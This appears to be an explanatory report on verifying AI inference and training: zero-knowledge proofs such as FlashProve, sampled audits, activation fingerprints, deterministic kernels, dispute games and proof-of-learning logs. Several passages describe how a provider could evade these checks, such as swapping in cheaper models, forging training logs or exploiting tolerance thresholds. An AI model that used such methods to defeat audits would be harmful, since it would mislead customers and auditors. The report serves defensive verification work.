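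When the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, it claimed to have made zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it said people had considered impossible. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labels its benchmarks "alpha results" and ran them on a single H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. Its system accepts up to about 16,000 tokens and uses integers for matrix multiplication, and the company calls both limits temporary. Its published tests include Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. All of these figures come from Attestable.

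The open-source system VerInf produced the first proof for a model as large as FlashProve's. Both systems used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that VerInf's was the only earlier proof of that model. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a detailed account of FlashProve's technical report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, also gives VerInf's published results.

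| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark | One H100 and 24 CPU cores |
| Length of text | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds for one request, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24 |
| Size of proof | 93.6 gigabytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

The proving times are hard to compare because a DGX Spark is a desktop machine and much slower than an H100, but FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's. VerInf's proof is two-fifths the size of the model's compressed weights, and checking it took longer than making it. Few customers would download and check a proof that large for one reply, but many could download FlashProve's 19 megabytes and wait 17 seconds.

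### How FlashProve became faster

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems for blockchains. Before answering any requests, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the model's weights. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, so it adds almost no computation per request. A customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, and then one proof per request.

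Most of the improvement in speed came from three design choices.

**Proving only the active weights.** Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain alternative sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert always runs. Only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any one token, and FlashProve's work grows with the number of active weights. The proof must also show, without revealing which experts ran, that the router chose correctly. Otherwise a provider could steer the reply by sending tokens to the wrong experts.

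The model's weights are too large for the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, so FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's ordinary memory and streams them onto the GPU a few layers at a time. This requires about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but it lets a provider make proofs on one GPU instead of a cluster.

A provider can send each reply immediately and prove it afterwards on separate hardware. The prover can then process the finished text in one pass, as DeepProve does, and batch many requests so that they share the work of opening the commitment to the weights. Proving one request on its own takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or a little over 9 seconds each. According to the FlashProve performance guide, quoted in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), a batch of 64 raises the speed by only about another tenth and is unreliable on 80-gigabyte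 cards.

If an H100 costs $3 an hour, each proof in a batch of 24 would cost less than one cent.

### Which tokens a proof covers

News reports gave FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens a second. That figure comes from dividing all the tokens in 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, including the prompts, by 223 seconds. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, establishing that the committed model gave that token the highest score. The speed was therefore about one checked output token every nine seconds.

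A proof of the first token gives a customer only weak evidence about the reply. If the reply begins with "The", a cheaper substitute model could easily have produced the same word, and the proof would not cover anything after it.

The researchers also tried checking every token of the reply, and 智东西 reports no measurable increase in proving time. This is plausible because the proof already has to cover the model's calculations at every position in the text, so confirming that each reply token had the highest score adds only a little work. In that test the system checked about 39 reply tokens a second, which is a better measure than 110 of how quickly FlashProve can verify what a model wrote. It is still about 27 times DeepProve's speed for Gemma 3 before DeepProve's work is divided among machines, although the hardware and the models differ.

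### Seventy times what?

Anthropic compared the GPU time for proofs with the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needed for the same requests. Proving took about 72 times as much in batches of 24, and about 94 times as much compared with vLLM at its heaviest tested load. The ratio is higher under heavy load because a server then spends less GPU time on each request. Large providers try to keep their GPUs busy, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for them.

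Sources describe the baseline for these figures differently. Constantin describes the figures as multiples of the cost of running the model normally, and Razzaq likewise gives the baseline as plain vLLM inference. According to 智东西, the comparison covers only prefill, the stage when a server processes the prompt.

The distinction matters because a server can read all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, but must write the reply one token at a time, going through the active weights again for each one. Writing therefore takes more GPU time per token than reading. If answering a request in full takes five times as much GPU time as prefill alone, an overhead of 72 times prefill is only about 14 times the GPU time for the full request. For a long prompt with a one-word answer, the overhead stays close to 72 times.

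The two systems also ran different versions of the model on different hardware, which complicates the comparison. vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version on eight H100s, while FlashProve ran an integer model converted from 4-bit weights on one H100. GPU time also leaves out the 24 CPU cores and the large host memory that the prover needs. The range of 70 to 95 fairly compares proving with efficient prefill, but it probably overstates the overhead for a service whose customers ask for long replies.

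### What FlashProve cannot yet prove

FlashProve limits the prompt and reply together to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and an operator's hidden instructions alone can exceed that limit. Anthropic imagines that a company might one day prove that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a piece of code and found no flaw. At 110 tokens a second, the proof would take about two and a half hours on one H100. Under the present limit, though, the company would have to split the examination into about a thousand separate attempts, none of which could look at much code.

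FlashProve also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. Many services choose at random among the likely tokens to make replies more varied. A proof system could in principle cover this if the provider committed to its random numbers in advance.

It also has the usual difficulty with integers. In one of Anthropic's examples, a cooking question, the floating-point model output a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer model output 8. If a provider serves the floating-point model, a reply may fail the check because of tampering or only because of rounding, and someone then has to find out which.

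The proof arrives after the reply, so it cannot prevent harm in the meantime. A customer could act on a malicious answer before learning that it was false, and a failed check cannot recover secrets that an attacker has already smuggled out in replies.

The fastest mode also has a weaker guarantee of secrecy. The team has used the proof assistant Lean to verify that the protocol hides the weights when it handles requests one at a time, but not yet when it handles them in batches. The formally verified mode takes 58 seconds of GPU time per request instead of 9, which raises the overhead from about 72 times prefill to about 450.

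Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", and has not announced a service that gives customers these proofs. The code is open, and anyone can download Maverick's weights under Meta's licence, so outsiders with an H100 can repeat the measurements.

Providers may have reasons to pay for such a system even if customers don't ask for proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proof of which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor confirm that the running model is the one outside evaluators tested. It would also help a developer detect tampering by its own staff.

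### Proving a random sample

A provider can prove only a sample of its replies. If a proof takes 90 times as much GPU time as prefill, proving one reply in 1,000 adds 90/1,000, or 9 per cent, to the GPU time for prefill. In the case above, where a full answer takes five times as much GPU time as prefill, this would add less than 2 per cent to the GPU time for the whole service.

Suppose a provider answers a million requests and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. An auditor demands proofs for 1,000 replies picked at random. On average, ten of these will have come from the cheaper model, and the provider cannot produce valid proofs for them unless that model's output happened to be exactly what the real one would have produced. The chance that the sample contains no replies from the cheaper model is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000.

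More generally, if each reply has a probability p of being picked, the chance of catching at least one of m substitutes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The chance of detection does not depend on the total number of requests. With p = 1/1,000, it reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 substitutes, whether the provider answers a hundred thousand requests or a hundred million.

| Replies swapped | Expected number caught | Chance of catching at least one |
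|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.99 per cent |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a provider that swaps models to save money, because a few swaps save too little to justify the risk and many swaps are likely to be caught. It does very little to protect someone an attacker targets with a single false answer. A small customer is also poorly protected if it samples only its own traffic. If five of its 500 replies are substitutes, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of picking one. Customers are better protected if an auditor samples all their traffic together and publishes any failures.

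The calculation holds only if the provider commits to all its prompts and replies before the auditor draws the sample, for instance by publishing a single hash of them every hour. Otherwise, the provider could wait to learn which requests the auditor had picked, rerun them on the right model, and present the new replies as the originals. Customers also need a way to check that the published hash covers the replies they received, so that the provider can't leave replies from a substitute model out of the record.

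The provider must also be unable to choose or predict the sample. If it knew the sample in advance, it could use the real model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The auditor could use a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery drawn after the provider publishes its hash. Deriving the sample from the hash alone would be less safe, because the provider could privately try different hashes, as with the Fiat–Shamir transform, until the sample missed most of the substituted responses.

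An auditor also has to treat a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, a provider that could not prove some of its replies might blame the missing proofs on crashes.

FlashProve's limits weaken the scheme further. Each proof has to cover the whole reply, not just its first token. A provider could confine its substitutions to requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which FlashProve cannot cover. Rounding could also produce false alarms. If 2 per cent of honest replies differ from those of the integer model, about 20 of the 1,000 sampled replies will fail because of rounding, compared with ten because of substitution. The auditor could then no longer treat a single failure as evidence of cheating. The simplest remedy is for the provider to serve the integer model, with greedy decoding.

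For the provider in the example, one H100 would take about two and a half hours to generate the sampled proofs, which would fill 19 gigabytes, compared with 19 terabytes for proofs of all the replies. An auditor would need nearly five hours to check them one after another. But Pogorelec reports that a single CPU thread needs only 21 seconds per proof, so an auditor with 24 threads and enough memory could check 24 proofs at once and finish in about 15 minutes.

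A check can also sample parts of the calculation behind a single reply. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the model's intermediate calculations, then reveals only the entries along randomly chosen paths through the network. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. That is fast enough that a provider could offer a check on every reply. The check is weaker than a full proof, though, because it can miss errors in the parts of the calculation that aren't revealed.

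## Checking inference by repeating part of it

A verifier who has a copy of the model can check a reply without a proof by feeding the prompt and the finished reply into that copy and seeing whether the results match. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a model can read a finished text in one pass 3 to 5 times as fast as it can write it. FlashProve needed about 72 times the GPU time of such a pass.

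### Who can repeat the work

Anyone with a suitable GPU can check inference this way if the model's weights are public, but if they are secret, only the developer and the people it chooses can do so. Karvonen and colleagues tried the check on commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

Developers have reasons to run this check on their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from picking the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. But a self-check gives outsiders no new evidence. To provide that evidence, the developer has to give an auditor access to the weights, along with real prompts and replies to test. No other outsider can repeat the test, so checking is limited to an appointed party.

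### Why honest machines disagree

Even an auditor with the right weights may compute different numbers than an honest provider did, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. The next two additions round the same way, so the total is 100. If two processor cores share the work, one may add 100 and 0.4 and get 100, while the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8. The sum of their results is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

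A GPU splits its sums in a similar way, and how it splits them depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason the same prompt can get different replies even under greedy decoding. In practice, the batch size varied with the load from other customers. When the company repeated one matrix product 1,000 times on the same GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that the differences came from cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

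The company also asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always with greedy decoding, and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Differences later in the text produced the other versions.

The result also depends on the chip and the software. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), each generation of NVIDIA chips adds the numbers within the smallest sums in its own fixed order, while the kernels (the programs for single operations) determine the order within larger sums. A major update to the kernel library changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

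### Making the results match exactly

One remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies were identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. It took 34 per cent longer than normal on average, compared with 62 per cent for the tuned Thinking Machines version. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels behind its V4 models, so the slowdown may have shrunk since then.

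Cankaya's own proposal doesn't change the kernels. The provider records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each step. Most of these rarely change, and the batch size is one whole number per step. A verifier with this record can repeat the additions in the same order, even without the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors, and in tests on parts of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced every bit of the intermediate results. The program doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. A few older kernels for compressed weights add in an unpredictable order, so no record would be enough to reproduce their results.

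Exact matching matters most when the verifier expects determined cheating, such as a country secretly breaking an agreement to limit AI development. Any tolerance for rounding differences gives a provider room to smuggle out data through its choices between nearly tied tokens, or to slip unreported work into a batch. With ordinary kernels, an extra request in the batch may change the rounding of the others, which would expose it. The remedy of using kernels that ignore batch size removes this clue.

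Repeating 3,200 requests would probably catch a provider that falsifies one record in 1,000. For a model with 100 billion active weights, Cankaya estimates that this would keep about three large server processors busy for a day, or at least ten times as many if they had to imitate a GPU.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Other checks allow for small differences in the numbers and are designed to distinguish rounding from cheating. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the values in the model's last layer. Storing them all would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of a small Llama model, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values from one token in every 32 and encodes them in a 258-byte polynomial. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

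The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the 128 values. It rejects the reply if more than 38 of them have the wrong power of two, or if the remaining digits differ too much. When honest providers used different GPUs and software, at most 28 values had the wrong power of two. At least 67 were wrong when the provider had secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 when it had used another model. The check raised no false alarms and missed no cheating in these tests. Making the fingerprint took about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

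The perfect score applies only to the changes that Ong and colleagues tried, which were fairly large. They warn that small edits to a prompt or slight further training would be much harder to detect, and that 8-bit arithmetic is hard to distinguish from the 16-bit arithmetic they used.

TOPLOC also can't verify which model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the reply, run the large model over it once, and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that forging fingerprints takes as much computing as the provider hoped to save by cheating. But by their own figures, processing a text is 3 to 5 times faster than generating it, so the provider could still save computing this way.

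*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a model partly on replies from computers whose owners it had no reason to trust. Checking the fingerprints was up to 100 times faster than generating the replies. The project paid for valid batches of replies and penalised invalid ones, and the owners did not know which batches it would check.

### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

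Karvonen and colleagues close the gap in TOPLOC by checking how the provider picked each token. Many services add a random number to each possible token's score and pick the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. If the customer chooses the seed, the verifier can generate the same random numbers and repeat the selection.

Suppose "Paris" has a score of 7.3 and "Lyon" 7.1, and the seed adds 0.2 to "Paris" and 0.9 to "Lyon". The totals are 7.5 and 8.0, so the model should output "Lyon". If the provider's reply has "Paris" instead, the verifier records a gap of 0.5. Rounding tends to change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so gaps from an honest provider are rare and mostly small. In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm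 if the average is too high.

This method, Token-DiFR, requires only that the provider use the agreed seed. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from different GPUs for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the method failed to detect a slight increase in the randomness of the replies, although it succeeded when the provider and verifier used the same hardware.

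Few commercial services let customers repeat the draw this way. A customer can instead ask for greedy decoding, which needs no seed, but a dishonest provider could use the real model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Karvonen and colleagues also built their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the internal values with a random matrix. It detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model wrote the text, so they recommend using both their checks when the stakes are high.

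### Opening random parts of the record

In the scheme by Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to its intermediate calculations and reveals a few of them. The customer can check a reply with only a commitment to the weights, without holding the weights themselves. The customer picks one of the numbers in the output at random, and the provider reveals the numbers and weights that produced it. The customer repeats that small calculation, then picks one of the revealed numbers at random and asks how the provider got it, continuing until they reach the prompt.

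For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model on the same machine. The revealed data was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof. Each check also discloses some of the weights, so a provider with a secret model could not offer many checks.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether a provider could pass off one model as another. The internal values of Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed on every path they tried, and none of about 3.5 million paths through forged records came close to the real values. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the experiments measured the distance from the true model's values, which a customer doesn't know. A customer can only test whether the revealed numbers are consistent with each other.

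A provider that alters a single number in a layer is much harder to catch. If the layer has 4,096 numbers, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one. A 95 per cent chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths, or about 40 gigabytes at 3.4 megabytes per path. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection against such changes to language models as an open problem.

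### Hiding known questions in an encrypted prompt

Some systems let a provider run a model on an encrypted prompt it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to test the provider. The customer hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and blocks them from influencing the rest. A trusted party has already published the scores the model should give for many such triples. If the returned scores match the published ones, the provider probably ran the right model.

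Honest runs differed from the published scores by at most 10.9 in total, while the smallest change tested, a single step of further training, produced a difference of 471. For a 100-token prompt, the provider has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing where the three tokens are.

The three extra tokens add almost no work, but the encryption is slow. A related protocol from the same paper took about a fifteenth as long as the best zero-knowledge method for one pass through Llama-2-7B, but it is still far slower than ordinary inference. The main weakness is that the provider can skip tokens. If it skips one of the 103 at random, there is a 97 per cent chance that the token isn't one of the three hidden ones and the provider passes the check, although skipping one token saves little work.

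### Dispute games

Two parties who have both run a model can settle a disagreement about its output even if the judge can't run the model. Virani (2026), in *AZR*, describes how this works on blockchains, which are far too limited to run a language model. The provider publishes its answer with a commitment to every step of the calculation. A challenger who gets a different answer compares the state of the two calculations at the halfway point. If the states match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The parties keep halving the disputed part until one step is left, which takes 40 rounds for a trillion steps, and the blockchain carries out that step itself.

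When nobody objects, the only extra work is publishing a hash. The game works only if honest machines get exactly the same results, because otherwise a rounding difference would look like fraud. One system Virani describes, opML, therefore runs the model inside a simulated processor that behaves identically on every machine.

If the calculations are exactly repeatable, an honest challenger wins the dispute, so there is no statistical error rate. But a false answer stands if nobody challenges it. At least one honest party has to be online, able to run the model and motivated to do so throughout the dispute period, which is seven days on the Optimism network. Anyone who acts on the answer before the period ends has no protection. If the weights are secret, only people the developer has given access to can challenge an answer.

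### Detection over many requests, certainty about one

A zkSNARK gives near-certainty about a single reply, even if that reply is the only false one a provider ever sends, whereas Token-DiFR tests a batch of tokens as a whole. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, and a batch that size can pass even if one short reply in it came from the wrong model. Like proofs of a random sample, such checks therefore work better against routine substitution than against a single targeted reply. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, about ten of every 1,000 honest batches will fail, so an auditor has to investigate a failure before accusing anyone.

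Exactly repeating the computation gives a clear result for one reply, but only to the party that repeats it. A zkSNARK can give the same assurance to anyone who has the proof and the commitment.

| Check | What the checker needs | Can outsiders use it if the weights are secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The weights and a record of the provider's set-up | No, only an appointed party |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The weights and the provider's fingerprints | No, only an appointed party |
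| Token-DiFR | The weights and the random seed | No, only an appointed party |
| Random openings | A commitment to the weights | Yes, but each check reveals some weights |
| Hidden tokens | Published scores from a trusted party | Not as designed, since it assumes public weights |
| Dispute game | An honest challenger who can run the model | Only through an appointed challenger |
| zkSNARK | A commitment to the weights and the proof | Yes |

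## Logging a training run and replaying parts of it

An auditor can also check a claim about training by repeating selected steps from a log that the developer kept while the model trained. The log is necessary because the finished weights don't show which data and steps produced them. Repeating the whole run is rarely an option. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on checking whether large training runs follow agreed rules, points out that a full repeat would cost as much as the original run. Developers would also be unwilling to hand over their data and weights.

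### What proof-of-learning records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a log with two uses in mind. A developer whose model someone had stolen could show a court that it had done the training. A company that spreads its training over other people's computers could check that they had done the work. The log contains:

- a copy of all the weights after every k steps (a checkpoint)
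- a list of the examples in each batch, and a hash of them
- the settings for each step, such as its size

The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a time stamp so that nobody else can present the same log first. The developer can withhold private data until the verifier asks for it, because the hashes prevent the developer from substituting other data later.

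1. It checks the starting weights. If the developer says that they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look like draws from the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a valid log of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In each epoch (one pass through the data), it picks the Q largest moves.
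3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k training steps on the logged data, which gives weights W′.
4. It compares W′ with the later checkpoint, W, and accepts if the distance between them is at most a threshold, δ.

The main tests used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. If checkpoints were saved every 12 steps and the verifier checked one of these intervals per epoch, it would repeat 2,400 steps, or about 3 per cent of the training run.

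The threshold δ allows for rounding differences between machines that run the same training steps correctly. Jia and colleagues measured these differences as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step for ResNet-20, the result was off by about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run with the same data, order and starting weights, it was off by about 0.96, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. Replay therefore works only over short stretches, and δ has to be larger than the rounding error of one stretch but much smaller than the distance between independently trained models.

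### Why a false log was supposed to be expensive

A thief who has a model's final weights and wants to claim to have trained it needs a training log that ends in those weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training the model, and they considered two ways a thief might try to do it.

The thief could work backwards, looking for weights that one training step would turn into the final ones, then for the weights before those, and so on. Testing each candidate takes a gradient calculation, which is the main work of a training step. Jia and colleagues conjectured that every such method would take this much computation, but they had no proof. When they went back 50 steps in this way, they also arrived at starting weights that failed the test for randomness.

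The thief could also train a fresh model briefly and then splice the stolen model onto the end of the log, which leaves one large jump. A verifier that checked one random step per epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding that jump, so the method checks the largest jumps first.

### False logs that passed

Later in 2021, Zhang and others published ways to make false logs with less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) re-examined these methods. Neither team could get one of them to work, and another worked only if the cheater could choose how often to save checkpoints, which the verifier should decide. But Fang's team, which included most of the inventors of proof-of-learning, produced false logs that passed verification under the original settings and took far less computation to make.

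Some of these logs exploited the threshold. The verifier accepts any difference smaller than δ, whether or not it comes from rounding, so these logs passed even when the verifier repeated every update. Other logs exploited the rule for choosing which updates to check. A cheater who knows that the verifier will repeat the five largest updates in each epoch can compute those five honestly and make up the rest.

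Fang and colleagues found that scaling the threshold with the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, but they concluded that nobody could currently prove the method secure against new ones. A proof would require a precise account of how rounding errors affect training, so that the verifier could set the tightest possible threshold. It would also have to show that knowing the final weights does not help anyone find a genuine training path to them that takes little computation. Both are open problems in the theory of learning.

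The researchers did not find a way to produce a log of only genuine steps with little computation. In one experiment, they looked for training examples that would move a cheat's model closer to the stolen one, and found none in the dataset. The successful attacks all relied on invalid steps that the verifier did not detect, so better checks might still make the method work.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that does not use the training data. The verifier constructs a small set of artificial images that would move the weights along roughly the path recorded in the log. If the path came from real training, it contains information about the real data, so the artificial images should be useful for training a new model. The verifier tests this by training new models on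 the images and measuring the models' accuracy. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose log gives the highest accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tested this against seven false logs, using three networks and two collections of images. With the largest sets of artificial images (500 or 1,000), the honest log's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best false log. With smaller sets it was often lower, and in the worst case it was only 0.54 times that of a false log. The margins are narrow and the networks are small, although the method did better on the larger networks and the harder images. The method also needs rival claimants with different logs for the same model, and a developer that says it trained only on licensed text usually has no such rival.

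### Whether different data could explain the same model

A developer that did train the model may still want to lie about the data. It could keep a genuine log but replace the examples it doesn't want to admit using. Researchers disagree about how easy this is.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that each training step uses only the average of the gradients in a batch. In a model with one weight, two examples with gradients of 3 and 5 have the same average as two others with gradients of 2 and 6. If the developer trained on the first pair and logged the second, a replay would give the same result. They were studying unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model. If a log without the data can lead to the same weights as a log with them, neither the weights nor the log can prove that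 the developer removed anything.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer accused of training on someone's records could defend itself by producing a log of a training run that reaches almost the same model without them. But if such logs are easy to make, they are weak evidence that the developer didn't use the records.

A real model has many weights, and the substitute has to match the average gradient for all of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 numbers. Fang and colleagues noted that one image can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible updates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) tested the published methods and found that a verifier could easily detect the forgeries because their gradients were not close enough to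 the originals. If the data can be any real numbers, there may be infinitely many exact substitutes, but a cheat has to find one that is permissible data, such as an ordinary image.

The two sides are partly applying different standards. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines a successful forgery as a batch without the unwanted data whose gradient differs from the original by less than a tolerance ε. Existing forgeries can meet this definition only if the tolerance is loose. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of data that would pass at a given tolerance. These bounds are more informative about a cheat who picks substitute data at random than about one who searches for it. So how much a log proves about data depends largely on how exactly the verifier can repeat a step.

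### Fixing the random choices and the rounding

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the trainer commits in advance to the seed for the random choices in training, so it cannot try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The method also relies on the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a log lists certain documents in the latest stretch of training, the checkpoint should do unusually well on them. The two tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

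The memory test is much better at showing that declared data were used than that no undeclared data were used. If a trainer uses all the declared documents and adds others, the declared ones will still leave traces. Experiments with a later system, *Training Witnesses*, confirmed that the method does not reliably detect such additions.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to handle rounding differences between machines. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

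With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same weights when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. An auditor that can expect an exact match doesn't have to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest trainer could exploit. The auditor still needs the data and enough computing power to repeat the training, so the public has to rely on the auditor.

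### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma moved the replay onto the trainer's own machines. A recording program runs alongside the training code and writes a certificate that others can check later.

1. It records a short sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that many training methods carry from step to step), and hashes of the data.
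2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new state.
3. It derives a random-looking number from the records so far, which decides whether to replay the update. In the main tests, it replayed 1 per cent of updates.
4. For a replay, it restores the old weights and state and runs the declared training step again. It compares the new sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer produced.
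5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces the signing key.

The trainer must commit to the result of an update before it learns whether that update will be replayed, so it cannot cheat only on the updates that won't be. The chain of hashes and signatures prevents anyone from changing, removing or reordering records afterwards without detection. Because the replay runs immediately on the same hardware, the program doesn't have to allow for differences between machines or store a long series of checkpoints.

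The sketch saves time because the program hashes a smaller table instead of every weight. The program makes the sketch by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed random table with fewer columns. For example, if a row contains the weights (4, 0, 1) and the fixed table has a single column, (1, 2, 3), the sketch is 4·1 + 0·2 + 1·3 = 7. Changing any one weight changes the result, so a cheat has to alter at least two weights to keep it at 7, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. With l columns, a change that leaves the sketch the same has to alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row. Anyone who has the final model can calculate its sketch and check that it appears in the certificate.

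Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with up to 2.02 billion weights. Training the largest, which was split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long with the system and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Nobody has yet reported a test at the scale of leading models, which are much larger and train on thousands of GPUs.

### What the certificate covers

What outsiders can learn depends on what the developer publishes. Under open training, the developer releases the weights, the data and the training procedure. Outsiders can then use the certificate to confirm which data went into the model and which did not.

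When a model's weights are open but its training data and procedure are private, outsiders can still check that particular material, such as the questions in a public exam, was not in the training data. The certificate contains a hash of every stretch of training text of a certain length, so a checker can hash the exam questions in the same way and look for matches. This finds only exact copies, so a trainer could avoid detection by rewording the questions. The hashes also let anyone with the certificate test whether any other text they can guess was in the private data.

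The certificate does not cover a model available only through an API. It also starts from whatever weights the trainer supplies. Liu and Sharma assume the verifier can inspect these weights, but inspection may not reveal what data an earlier developer used. Proof-of-learning deals with this by requiring a log for the starting model as well.

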